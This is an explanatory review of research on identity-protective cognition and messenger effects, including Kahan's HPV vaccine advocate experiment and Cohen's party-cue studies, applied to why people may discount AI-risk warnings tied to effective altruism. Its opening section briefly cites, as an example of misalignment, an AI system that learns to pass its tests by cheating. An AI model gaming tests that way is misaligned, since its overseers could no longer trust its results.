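# Identity-protective cognition and AI risk warnings from distrusted messengers

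## What does it mean to reject a warning because of who gives it?

Identity-protective cognition is people's tendency to accept or reject factual claims in whatever way protects their standing in a group they belong to. Researchers in law and psychology developed the idea to explain why citizens with access to the same science divide along political lines over climate change, handguns or vaccines. The idea is relevant to AI because commentators often connect the gravest warnings about AI with one small movement, effective altruism, and people who dislike the movement may discount the warnings too. Whether they do this is a separate question from whether they would be wrong to.

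Suppose a woman who owns a machine shop hears a retired general she has admired for years say on the radio, "An AI system could slip out of its makers' control, and nobody yet knows how to prevent it." She is uneasy, and that evening she looks for more about it. Now suppose instead that the speaker runs a charity funded by effective altruists, of whom she has a low opinion. She changes the station. Both speakers used the same words, and neither offered any evidence.

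A messenger is the person, organisation or movement that an audience takes to be the source of a warning. The general and the charity director are both messengers. To this listener, the director is also an out-group messenger, because she places him in a rival political or cultural group. She uses what she knows about each man as a source cue, which is information about who holds or states a view that guides whether someone accepts it. A party cue is a source cue that consists of the position of a political party or its leader.

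The sentence on the radio describes misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers and users did not intend. A small example is a system that learns to pass its tests by cheating. Some researchers fear that misalignment in a far more capable system would be an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Others think the danger is remote. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and work can do the most good, and AI risk is one of its priorities. One of its largest donors ran the crypto exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022.

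### Three routes from the speaker to the belief

The listener may be treating the speaker's identity as evidence of competence or honesty. She might think that a general has spent his career around machines that must not fail, and that the director would lose his salary if people stopped worrying. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. If she thinks the general would speak up with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not, his warning has a ratio of 6 and should make her considerably more confident that the danger is real. If she thinks the corresponding probabilities for the director are 0.9 and 0.8, his ratio is barely above 1, and she learns almost nothing from his warning. She could be badly mistaken about both men, but she would still be trying to get the answer right.

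She may instead take the director's warning as a sign that worry about AI belongs to the other side. Like most people, she has no settled view on AI and little time to form one, so she goes along with what people like her think. She can reject the warning for this reason without thinking him dishonest or foolish.

Or she may reject the claim because agreeing with it threatens her. Agreeing would mean conceding that people who look down on her were right, and perhaps inviting regulators into businesses like her own. The speaker's identity matters here because it makes agreeing more threatening.

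Identity-protective cognition concerns allegiance and threat, not the weighing of evidence. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people have a mostly unconscious motive to bring their factual beliefs into line with their group's. Groups give their members status and self-esteem as well as material help, and a conflicting belief can distance a person from other members, interfere with practices the group cares about, or make the whole group look incompetent.

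Rejecting a warning because of who gives it is easy to confuse with the credibility heuristic, the habit of giving more weight to experts and advocates who seem to share one's values. Kahan points out that nobody can work out alone how large the risk from global warming or genetically modified food is, so everyone has to defer to somebody. People then credit those who share their values with knowledge and honesty. The heuristic therefore appears to be a way of weighing evidence, although the evidence may be poor, since an advocate can share a listener's view of the family and know nothing about nuclear reactors.

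Biased assimilation means judging evidence as stronger when it agrees with what one already believes, and it can happen without a messenger. Kahan illustrates it with an experiment on nanotechnology, which about 80% of Americans had then heard little or nothing about. He and his colleagues gave some participants balanced information on risks and benefits and gave the others none. Those without information held much the same views whatever their values. Those who read the information split in the directions their attitudes to technological and environmental risk would suggest. Kahan acknowledges that this stretches the concept, because most of these people had a predisposition but no earlier belief about nanotechnology to defend.

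### The two worldview scales

Cultural cognition is Kahan and colleagues' theory that people's perceptions of risk follow their values about how society should be ordered. It builds on *Risk and Culture* (1982), in which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that disputes about danger are fundamentally disputes about the ideal society. Calling an activity harmful invites restrictions on it and blame for the people who engage in it. People who admire commerce therefore have a reason to doubt that it poisons rivers, while people who see it as a source of injustice have a reason to believe that it does.

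Douglas had already classified ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" runs from societies where people fend for themselves to those where they depend on one another. "Grid" runs from societies where anyone may take any role to those where roles depend on sex, descent, age or office. Kahan and colleagues turned these dimensions into two attitude scales and defined a person's worldview as their position on both. One scale sets individualism against communitarianism, with items such as "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money." The other sets hierarchy against egalitarianism, with items such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country."

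Karl Dake had earlier measured each outlook on a separate scale, and some respondents scored as both committed hierarchists and committed egalitarians. The theory makes no definite prediction about such people. Two continuous scales avoid this problem by giving each person a single point on the map. These scales are also distinctly American, as Douglas herself remarked, and Kahan suspects that they would work poorly in translation.

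Kahan differs from Douglas and Wildavsky on what causes people's beliefs about risk. In their account, people hold certain beliefs about risk because those beliefs sustain a way of life. This leaves unclear how the needs of a way of life come to shape what an individual believes. Kahan proposes psychological mechanisms to explain this, including identity-protective cognition.

### The white male effect

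Surveys had repeatedly found that white men in the United States worry less than women and minorities do about many hazards, from pollution and handguns to blood transfusions and red meat. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) applied the term to this pattern, which did not involve a messenger, and found the available explanations inadequate. Ignorance of science could not be the reason, because the gap remained after controlling for education, and men and women differed even among scientists who assess risks for a living. Women's role as caregivers could not explain why Black men's ratings resembled women's. Feelings of political powerlessness explained only part of the difference.

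Their own hypothesis was that some white men had more to lose from the claims. Hierarchical men earn esteem by running companies and public institutions, so the claim that industry is poisoning people is an accusation against them. Hierarchical women earn esteem mainly in the home, so they have less at stake. Individualist men and women both prize success in the market, so they should be about equally sceptical. Egalitarians and communitarians should show no gap, since the claims don't threaten anything they prize.

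*Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier draft, reports a telephone survey of 1,844 American adults in the summer of 2004, with 32 worldview items and questions on environmental risk, guns and the health risk of abortion. Among people who were both hierarchical and individualist, white men averaged 2.61 on the index of environmental concern, white women 2.90 and Black women 3.31. Among egalitarian communitarians, the same three groups averaged 3.23, 3.35 and 3.34, and the differences were not statistically significant. Nearly half of the white men fell into the hierarchical and individualist quarter of the worldview map, compared with 8% of the Black men. When the regression treated white hierarchical men as a separate category, neither sex nor race predicted environmental concern in the rest of the sample.

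The abortion result was more telling because here the theory predicted that hierarchists would be more worried than egalitarians. Hierarchists of both sexes did rate abortion as more dangerous to a woman's health, and among white respondents, hierarchical women were the most worried. The researchers had reasoned that abortion rights seem to slight motherhood as a source of esteem. Worldviews, then, do not make people more or less fearful in general. One finding did not fit the theory. Black respondents saw more danger in abortion than white respondents did, even after the researchers controlled for worldview, and the draft describes its after-the-fact explanation as conjectural.

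Adding the worldview scales raised the share of variation in environmental concern that the model explained from 21% to 27%, a real improvement that still left most of the variation unexplained. Party identification still predicted concern, though more weakly. A larger problem is that a survey shows who believes what, but the reasons have to be inferred. In the 2005 draft, Kahan and colleagues attributed the pattern to "cultural status anxiety" and left the mechanism for future experiments to identify. Their candidates included gut feeling, avoidance of inconsistency, biased assimilation and trust in one's own side. In the article published two years later, they attributed the pattern to identity-protective cognition. The pattern fits that explanation well, but it would also fit several of the others.

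### What would tell the routes apart

Return to the listener who changed the station. Each route implies something different about what would bring her round.

| If she is responding to | This should change her view | This should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the speaker | Learning that the director has a strong record of correct warnings, or gains nothing from this one | Whether her friends will find out what she thinks |
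| The side the belief belongs to | Learning that politicians she votes for share the worry | Proof that the director is honest |
| A threat to her standing | Hearing the warning together with a remedy her own group favours | The director's qualifications |

Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment close to the case in the last row. They gave participants a newspaper article in which a panel of scientists reported that the earth was warming, that humans were the cause and that the consequences would be catastrophic. In one version, the panel recommended stricter pollution controls, and in the other, expanding nuclear power. The remedy has no bearing on whether the planet is warming, yet Kahan reports that individualists and hierarchists, who tend to like nuclear power, gave the findings more credit in the nuclear version.

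Threat may well explain that, but a reader who wanted only the truth might also take a recommendation of nuclear power as evidence that the scientists are not the usual activists and so deserve more trust. The review article *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* raises this objection to the whole literature, arguing that the findings fit equally well with citizens who are trying to be accurate and who differ over which evidence is credible.

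One way past the difficulty is to change the listener's motive without changing the message. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, did this in a survey experiment on an energy law, and found that prompting people to form an accurate opinion affected how far they reasoned through their party commitment. If everyone had already been aiming for accuracy, the prompt should have made no difference. Another approach compares people by how carefully they think. Kahan, in *Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection*, found ideologically motivated thinking most likely among those who scored highest on a test of cognitive reflection, and took this as a sign that such thinking serves to display loyalty to one's group. The result is strong evidence against the idea that people rely on group identity because they don't make the effort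 to think. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they honestly disagree about which sources to trust, since careful reasoning can also increase disagreement between two people who start from different authorities.

A poll on AI would also be hard to interpret because people's views of a claim affect whether they trust the person making it. Kahan describes an experiment in which participants judged whether an author with a doctorate from one elite university and a post at another was a trustworthy expert. They were far more likely to say yes when the author took the position that their own worldview favoured. A poll might find that people who dismiss AI risk also distrust effective altruists, but it could not show which attitude came first. To find that out, an experimenter has to keep the words fixed and assign the speaker at random, as Kahan and colleagues did with arguments about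 the HPV vaccine.

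## What happened when experimenters changed who gave the warning?

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a common sexually transmitted infection and the main cause of cervical cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a vaccine against it in 2006, and Americans soon began arguing over whether states should require it for schoolgirls. Kahan (2007), in *Cultural Advocacy and the HPV Vaccine*, explained that the dispute touched on premarital sex, parental authority and the power of the state, but was too new for most people to have a gut reaction to it. This made it suitable for an experiment on messengers, because researchers could watch opinions form while controlling who made the arguments.

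Kahan, Braman and colleagues ran the experiment in 2007, described it in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2008), and published the final version in 2010. The participants were 1,538 American adults from a national online panel who had already answered 12 questions on hierarchy and 18 on individualism. The researchers expected hierarchists to find the vaccine risky because vaccinating schoolgirls seemed to condone sex outside traditional norms, and individualists to find it risky because a mandate overrides private decisions. They therefore expected hierarchical individualists to worry most and egalitarian communitarians least.

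Every participant first read that some public health experts favoured vaccinating all girls against HPV by the age of 12 and that others opposed it. A group of 254 then gave their opinions straight away. Another 252 first read two short arguments, side by side, from unnamed policy experts. The expert in favour warned that nearly half of sexually active Americans catch HPV, and claimed that the vaccine protects against the strains behind 70% of the cancers the virus causes. The expert against warned that vaccinated girls would feel falsely secure and have more unprotected sex, and that the vaccine might have dangerous side effects. The remaining 1,032 participants read the same two arguments, each shown with a photograph of its supposed author and a list of his books.

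The researchers measured the outcome with seven questions, including whether the vaccine was safe for girls and whether it would make them more sexually active. They combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 4, where a higher score means that someone sees more risk and less benefit in vaccination.

### Four invented advocates

To give the authors recognisable values, the researchers showed separate people a photograph of a man and asked them to guess how he would answer the worldview questions. In later rounds they added book titles. They kept adjusting until people reliably placed four men in four different quarters of the worldview map. The hierarchical individualist had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and the egalitarian communitarian had supposedly written *People Before Profit!* and *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*.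 All four were white men, so that race and sex would not confuse the comparison, and participants read that each taught at a major university.

The researchers then matched arguments to advocates at random. Each participant saw one of 12 possible pairings, in which one of the four advocates argued for the vaccine and another argued against it.

Participants and advocates all had a position on the same two scales, so the researchers could calculate the distance between any two of them:

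distance = √[(difference in hierarchy)² + (difference in individualism)²]

A participant's affinity score was their distance from the vaccine's supporter minus their distance from its opponent, so a positive score means they were closer to the opponent. With worldview held constant, each extra unit of affinity was associated with a 0.19-point rise in perceived risk (standard error 0.07). A participant who stands 1.3 units from the supporter and 0.4 from the opponent has a score of 0.9, which adds about 0.17 points to the estimate of her perceived risk. If the two men swap arguments, her score becomes −0.9, which lowers the estimate by about 0.17 points instead.

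### How wide the gap was

The table shows the estimated scores of people one standard deviation from the average on both scales. In the expected alignment, a hierarchical individualist argues against the vaccine and an egalitarian communitarian argues for it. In the unexpected alignment, they swap arguments. In the equal alignment, both advocates' values are equally far from the participant's.

| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
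|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without named authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Advocates in the expected alignment | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Advocates in the unexpected alignment | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Advocates in the equal alignment | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

People who had read no arguments hardly differed by worldview. Reading balanced arguments without named authors more than tripled the gap, which Kahan and colleagues attribute to biased assimilation. The gap was widest when people heard someone like themselves defend the position they already leaned towards. When the advocates switched sides, it shrank until the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists, the other pair of opposites, showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.62 when the advocates took the expected sides and almost none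 when they switched.

Swapping the advocates narrowed the gap between the groups, lowering the hierarchical individualists' perceived-risk score by 0.34 and raising the egalitarian communitarians' by 0.33. A health official who used a surprising advocate to reassure doubters would therefore have worried the vaccine's natural supporters by about the same amount. Both groups still perceived much more risk than people who had read nothing. Reading the two arguments without attribution raised average perceived risk from 2.31 to 2.81, a larger shift than the swap produced in either group.

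Both halves of the result come from one coefficient, 0.19. The researchers fitted a straight line to the answers of all 1,032 participants who saw advocates, then read the last three rows of the table off that line. Because the line is straight, an expected advocate must widen the gap by as much as an unexpected one narrows it. The experiment therefore supports a single finding, that people lean towards the position of whichever advocate is closer to them. Testing whether an ally's surprising stance has an extra effect would need a different analysis.

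The increase from 0.57 to 0.83 is also less certain than the drop from 0.83 to 0.16, because participants who saw advocates took part in a later wave than the others. The researchers tested the three advocate alignments against one another, not against the earlier wave.

In a Yale University announcement, *Cultural Cognition Project Study Sheds Light on Reactions to HPV Vaccine* (2010), Kahan said he had not expected the advocates' effect to be larger than that of biased assimilation. Whether it was larger depends on the comparison. Moving from the expected to the unexpected alignment cut the gap by 0.67, more than the 0.41 that anonymous arguments had added, but moving from the expected to the equal alignment cut it by only 0.33. Worldview and affinity together explained 7% of the variation in perceived risk among people who saw advocates, so most of the disagreement had other sources.

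### Trusting an ally or discounting a rival

The affinity score subtracts one distance from another, so it rises just as much when the supporter of the vaccine moves further from the participant as when the opponent moves closer. The coefficient therefore combines two reactions, crediting an ally and discounting a rival, and it could look the same if people responded only to allies. This makes it hard to tell from the coefficient how people react to warnings from distrusted messengers. Also, unlike the machine-shop owner who heard the charity director on the radio, no participant heard a rival's warning alone, because there was always a second expert who disagreed.

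It is also unclear why affinity matters. In the published paper, Kahan and colleagues attribute the effect to the credibility heuristic, but they acknowledge that they did not find out how shared values produce credibility. They suggest that later researchers test whether people see an advocate like themselves as more knowledgeable, more honest or simply more likeable.

In his 2007 essay, Kahan gave an explanation closer to identity-protective cognition. When participants watched two advocates who shared their values disagree, he wrote, one advocate was taking a position that people with those values usually reject. This showed participants that someone like them could believe it, so they had less reason to fear that agreeing would cut them off from their peers. The explanation is plausible, but the published figures provide little support for it. The equal alignment includes both pairs of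 congenial advocates and pairs of uncongenial ones, and the explanation applies only to the congenial pairs. Its gap of 0.50 is also only slightly smaller than the 0.57 gap for anonymous arguments.

The use of invented advocates is open to criticism because participants knew only the men's faces, university posts and a few book titles that signalled their loyalties. With so little else to go on, people may have relied on those loyalties more than they would with a real person who has an employer, a record of past predictions and perhaps a scandal. But loyalties could also matter more with a real messenger, who can provoke stronger dislike than a stranger's book list. Kahan and colleagues proposed repeating the work with recognisable sources such as the FDA.

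No one appears to have repeated the HPV experiment with the same four advocates, so its central estimate rests on one sample from 2007. Studies of related questions give mixed support. A replication of an online experiment on scientists who disclose their values found no sign that readers trusted a scientist more when they shared the scientist's values. Disclosing a value signals identity much less strongly than *The War on American Manhood* does, so both results can be right, but together they suggest that the effect may depend on how clearly a messenger's identity is signalled. Kahan's reason for choosing a new issue also depends on the assumption that people rely on trusted authorities most when they know little themselves. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues note in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* that recent research has given mixed support to the best-known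 finding of that kind.

A different problem is that the worldview scales may overlap with political ideology. Kahan and colleagues recorded whether participants were liberal or conservative but left this out of their analysis because worldview had predicted risk perceptions better in earlier studies. Yet hierarchical individualists look a lot like American conservatives, and egalitarian communitarians look a lot like liberals. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, a study of attitudes to immigration by other researchers, merged the two scales by averaging all 12 items of a short version into one index, and treated a high score as a conservative profile. The index was acceptably consistent (α = 0.73, where 1 would mean that the items measure exactly the same thing), which is some reason to suspect that the two dimensions often behave like a single liberal-conservative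 one.

Some of the hierarchy items also overlap with the subject of the experiment. One is the statement that many social problems come from the decline of the family in which the man works and the woman stays at home. People who agree with that would probably feel uneasy about vaccinating girls against a sexually transmitted virus. This overlap weakens the claim that worldviews explain the gap between groups. It weakens the finding about advocates much less, because the experimenters randomly assigned arguments to advocates. Calling the affinity "cultural" rather than political may be a matter of labelling.

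Researchers still use the scales. *Integrating sociocultural theories to inform public health response*, a December 2025 study of attitudes to COVID-19, used the long version, with 17 items on individualism and 13 on hierarchy, and kept the two scores separate.

### When the conclusion decides who is an expert

Unlike the HPV experiment, which gave the same words to different speakers, *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2010) kept the speaker the same and changed his conclusion. The researchers invented scientists with elite academic credentials who wrote about climate change, the disposal of nuclear waste, or laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Some participants read that the scientist considered the danger serious, and others read that the same man considered it slight. Participants then judged whether he was a trustworthy expert.

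Hierarchical individualists were much more willing to accept him as an expert when he played the danger down, while egalitarian communitarians were much more willing when he stressed it. Both groups readily accepted him when he agreed with them, so neither was rejecting expertise as such.

Participants also disagreed along the same lines about what most scientists believe. The experiment suggests how this could happen among people who all respect science. Someone who credits only the experts she agrees with will mostly remember experts who share her view, and she can sincerely report that most scientists do too. Impressive credentials would then do little to make an unwelcome warning more persuasive, because people would use the warning to decide whether the credentials count. However, the researchers measured opinions of the author, not whether people who accepted him as an expert also changed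 their minds about the risk.

Critics have focused on the apparent prediction that, if people accept only experts they find congenial, telling the public that nearly all climate scientists agree will fail to persuade people or will divide them further. Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported in 2015 that a message about the scientific consensus strengthened people's beliefs about climate change, which raised their support for public action. In 2017 Kahan reanalysed their data and objected that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from those who didn't, in either those beliefs or that support. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, defended the original conclusion with a large replication. They also cited state-level surveys in which awareness of the consensus and belief in human-caused warming had risen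 together over six years, while liberals and conservatives moved closer on whether a consensus exists.

Later evidence favours the critics on this point. Većkalov and Geiger found that consensus messages corrected misperceptions without polarising people. The messages worked better on right-leaning audiences and on people with little trust in climate scientists, the groups one would expect to dismiss them, perhaps partly because these groups held more misperceptions to begin with and so had more to correct.

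The two lines of research can be reconciled because their participants answered different questions. Kahan and his co-authors asked people to judge one scientist, and a reader can easily decide that one man is a crank. A consensus message reports the agreement of a whole profession, so the reader has no individual to dismiss. The 2011 journal version of *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* remains good evidence that a messenger's conclusion affects his credibility, but it is poor evidence that people won't accept expert agreement once they have heard about it.

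### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted cancers

Kahan has used these experiments to explain why states resisted requiring the HPV vaccine after accepting the one for hepatitis B virus (HBV). Like HPV, HBV spreads through sex and causes cancer, in its case of the liver. Yet when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended universal HBV vaccination, states added it to their school requirements with little controversy. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, point out that more than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the HBV vaccine while legislatures were arguing over HPV. Dozens of states considered an HPV mandate in the years after the CDC recommended that vaccine, and all but one rejected it.

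They put most of the blame on Merck, which made the first HPV vaccine. Merck applied for fast-track approval, which the FDA reserves for serious conditions. Cervical cancer qualified, but only women get it, so the FDA approved the vaccine only for girls. Americans first heard of it as a shot against a sexually transmitted disease for 11- and 12-year-old girls, and headline writers asked whether it would promote promiscuity. Ordinary review would have taken perhaps three years longer and covered both sexes. The FDA approved the vaccine for boys in 2009.

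Merck also paid for a national campaign to get state legislatures to mandate the vaccine. Groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval as long as no one made it compulsory. The campaign worked through Women in Government, a group with a reputation for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion. States normally leave such decisions to public health boards, which attract little attention from campaigners or the press. Kahan and Landrum argue that if the boards had decided, parents would have heard about the vaccine from paediatricians they had chosen and trusted, as they had with HBV. Instead, parents heard about it from news coverage of rival camps' competing claims.

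Merck may have hurried because it wanted to secure the market before GlaxoSmithKline could launch a rival vaccine. Kahan and Landrum report this motive as a suggestion. The Cultural Cognition Project's *HPV Vaccine*, a web page from Kahan's research group, presents it as fact.

One episode resembles the unexpected alignment from the experiment. In 2007 Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls, and observers took this as a sign that opposition on the right might soften. Reporters then discovered that Merck had contributed to his re-election campaign. The legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it. Defying his own side is strong evidence of what a politician believes, but it becomes much weaker evidence once people learn that an interested company has given him money. Kahan and colleagues say it is sensible for people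 who suspect such manipulation to conclude that the case being made to them is weak.

The comparison fits the theory well, but two cases can't isolate a cause the way random assignment can. Merck's strategy changed several things at once: the vaccine was for girls only, legislators decided instead of health boards, a partisan group did the lobbying, and a drug company paid for it. Any one of these alone might have started the fight. HBV also spreads through blood and from mother to child, so parents could think of it as something other than a sexual disease. Merck had also made the painkiller Vioxx, which had hurt its reputation by 2006, and critics of the HPV vaccine brought this up. Kahan and Landrum chose their two cases knowing how both had turned out, but they are fairly careful and describe Merck's decisions as one likely cause among many.

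They overstate how closely the experiments apply to HBV. They write that the experiments showed people of all outlooks converging when they formed the same impression of what experts thought. But in the HPV experiment, every participant read that experts disagreed, including those who read no arguments. The groups converged when two disagreeing experts had swapped sides, and no condition resembled a parent whose paediatrician simply recommends an injection that other paediatricians recommend too. A 2010 experiment by Sarah Gollust and colleagues, which the Cultural Cognition Project cites, provides more direct support. Reading about political conflict over the HPV vaccine reduced people's usual confidence in public health experts.

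Rhode Island took the quieter route in 2015, when its health authorities required the HPV vaccine for seventh-graders through the ordinary administrative process, without a legislative vote. By then the FDA had approved the vaccine for boys and nine years had passed since the first headlines, so we can't tell from Rhode Island's experience what would have happened if Merck had taken that route in 2006.

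## How strong are party cues compared with the argument itself?

The HPV experiment moved the same two arguments between speakers, so it could not show how much the speaker matters compared with the argument. That requires varying both, as Geoffrey Cohen did in *Party Over Policy* (2003) by presenting American university students with invented welfare programmes.

For his first experiment, Cohen selected 48 students who were firmly liberal, Democratic and in favour of welfare, and 31 who were conservative, Republican and generally against it. He told them he was studying memory for current events and gave them what looked like a newspaper report on a state's welfare proposal. In the generous version, a family with one child received almost $800 a month, full medical insurance and $2,000 in food stamps, with a guaranteed job when the benefits ended. In the harsh version, the family received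 $250 a month, partial insurance and no food stamps, and all benefits ended permanently after 18 months. No real American programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second.

Cohen varied the parties' positions separately from the content. Half of the students read that 95% of House Democrats but only 10% of House Republicans supported the proposal, and the other half read the reverse. Each report also quoted a politician from each party. The students then rated the proposal from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

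| Proposal and its supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Changing the backer shifted the liberals' average rating by 2.3 points and the conservatives' by 2.8. Students who read the same report typically differed by about one point, so the effect exceeds two standard deviations in both groups, which is very large for an experiment on attitudes.

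Cohen's conclusion that the party cue had reduced the persuasive effect of the content "to nil" seems too strong, given his own figures. The students had noticed what the proposals contained, since both groups gave a proposal a higher rating when it went against its backers' reputation. Even conservatives rated a generous Republican plan above a harsh one. Cohen had not predicted this. He suggested that people may prefer moderates, think harder about a surprising message, or trust politicians more when they depart from their usual bias.

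### Careful readers who followed their party

A second experiment, with 54 liberal students, added reports that did not mention the parties. Without party cues, the students preferred the generous plan (4.75) to the harsh one (3.31), but with cues they preferred a harsh Democratic plan (5.00) to a generous Republican one (3.20). Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare were no less affected by the cues.

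Cohen tested in a third experiment whether students had skimmed the report and relied on their party's position instead. Conservatives read both plans side by side and again reversed their preference once they knew the parties' positions. Those who received the cue said they had read just as closely as those who did not, and they remembered about as many details of the plans (9.8 on average, against 10.1). Cohen proposes that a group's position changes what its members take a policy to be. A conservative who hears that Republicans support job training may think of helping people to help themselves rather than of government spending. The third experiment did not support this explanation, because the cue did not make the students' written thoughts any more favourable to their party's plan. In a fourth experiment, however, Cohen did find such a shift in how students perceived the policy's factual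 qualities and moral connotations.

The students denied that their party had influenced them. In the first experiment, they rated the proposal's details at 5.71 out of 7 for importance to their opinion, their own philosophy of government at 5.88, and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at 3.25. But they thought party positions would sway other people, especially their opponents. Surveys that simply ask people whether a messenger's reputation affects their view of a risk may therefore miss much of the effect.

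The size of Cohen's effects is less certain than their direction. He chose committed partisans, and his samples were small. The politicians' quotations also gave students some reasons in addition to the party cue. When he removed the quotations in a follow-up with 29 liberals, learning that Democrats opposed the generous plan lowered its rating by 1.1 points, compared with nearly 1.6 in the second experiment, which included them. The samples were different, so the comparison is rough, but some of the original effect probably came from what the politicians said.

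### When people know what a policy does

For *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock ran two experiments in which he gave people news reports about health-care policy and varied both the policy and the parties' positions. The description of the policy affected people's attitudes at least as much as the party cues did, and the cues did not stop people from thinking about the policy. Bullock used these results to challenge the idea that partisans ignore content, but his optimism was limited because people outside an experiment rarely have even a modest amount of information about a policy.

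Later work supports him on the value of information. In two large experiments summarised in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Tappin and McKay tested the effects of having information and thinking hard separately. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but encouraging them to think harder did not measurably weaken it. This fits Cohen's finding that students who had read the report carefully still followed their party.

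The amount of policy information doesn't fully explain why Cohen and Bullock reached different conclusions, because Cohen's reports were also detailed. The students in his study knew the monthly payment and the time limit, and without a cue they could tell which plan they preferred. The choice of participants may explain more of the difference. Cohen's students identified strongly with a party and cared about welfare, and they learned that nearly all of their party's representatives were on one side. Many people in a broader sample would feel less loyal to a party, and many real policies divide a party more evenly.

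The measured effect of a party cue also depends on whether the issue is real or invented. Nobody could have heard of Cohen's welfare plans, so each student learned the party's position for the first time in the experiment. On a real issue, many people already know where their party stands, and a reminder gives them little reason to change their minds. An experiment can then find a small effect even if the party shaped those opinions years earlier. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) reports that party cues in actual news coverage barely changed most people's views on policy. This may be because people already knew their party's position, or because cues in ordinary news are weaker than the ones researchers write.

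According to *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, partisans are less willing to follow a party leader in an ideologically unexpected direction on an issue they care about. This resistance is weaker for an unfamiliar technological risk, because few people already hold a strong position on it.

### Can an argument survive a leader's opposition?

An argument may still persuade people even if a party cue moves them more. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this with Trump and Biden voters in the United States for *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, using 24 real policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite position to the message.

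A simple equation shows what they were looking for:

support = a + b × message + c × cue + d × (message × cue)

Here "message" is 1 for people who read the argument and 0 for everyone else, and "cue" is 1 for people who learned of their leader's opposition. The argument alone changes support by b and the cue alone by c. The last term, d, shows whether the argument works less well on people who also received the cue.

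Suppose that 40% of a party's voters support a policy, that hearing an argument in favour raises this to 45%, and that hearing that their leader opposes it lowers support to 30%. If the two effects are separate, support among voters who hear both should be 35%, so the argument still adds five points. If the leader's opposition makes voters stop listening, support might be 31%, so the argument adds only one point.

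The results followed the first pattern. The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did, but there was no sign that they made the arguments meaningfully less effective. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand describes partisans as treating the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and found that the result held under several additional checks.

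This is good evidence against the idea that party loyalty makes people ignore arguments. It is compatible with Cohen's large effects, because a cue can outweigh an argument without cancelling it. However, the experiment put less partisan pressure on participants than real politics does in one respect, because they learned only what the leader thought, without the justifications and talking points that partisan media would normally supply. Tone may also matter. In *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025), Jin Woo Kim stirred up partisan feeling before showing people information in civil or uncivil language.

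The experiment also didn't test the situation of the machine-shop owner, who distrusted the speaker himself. Its participants had a trusted leader who disagreed with an argument, but no particular reason to distrust the person making it.

### Telling people that the messenger is on the other side

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, came closer to her situation by attaching the cue to the messenger, ChatGPT. They recruited 2,144 Americans online in December 2025 and January 2026, using quotas to approximate the population by party, age and sex. Each participant agreed at least moderately with one of six economic policy claims that mainstream academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each then had a three-round conversation with the chatbot,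 which ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

- The control group saw a blank waiting screen.
- A second group read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, with no mention of a party.
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read about material from mainstream media and universities, and Democrats about material from cable news, X and conservative websites.
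- The last group read the same text plus facts about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans learned that he had donated to Democrats and once compared Trump to Hitler, and saw him pictured with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw him pictured with Trump.

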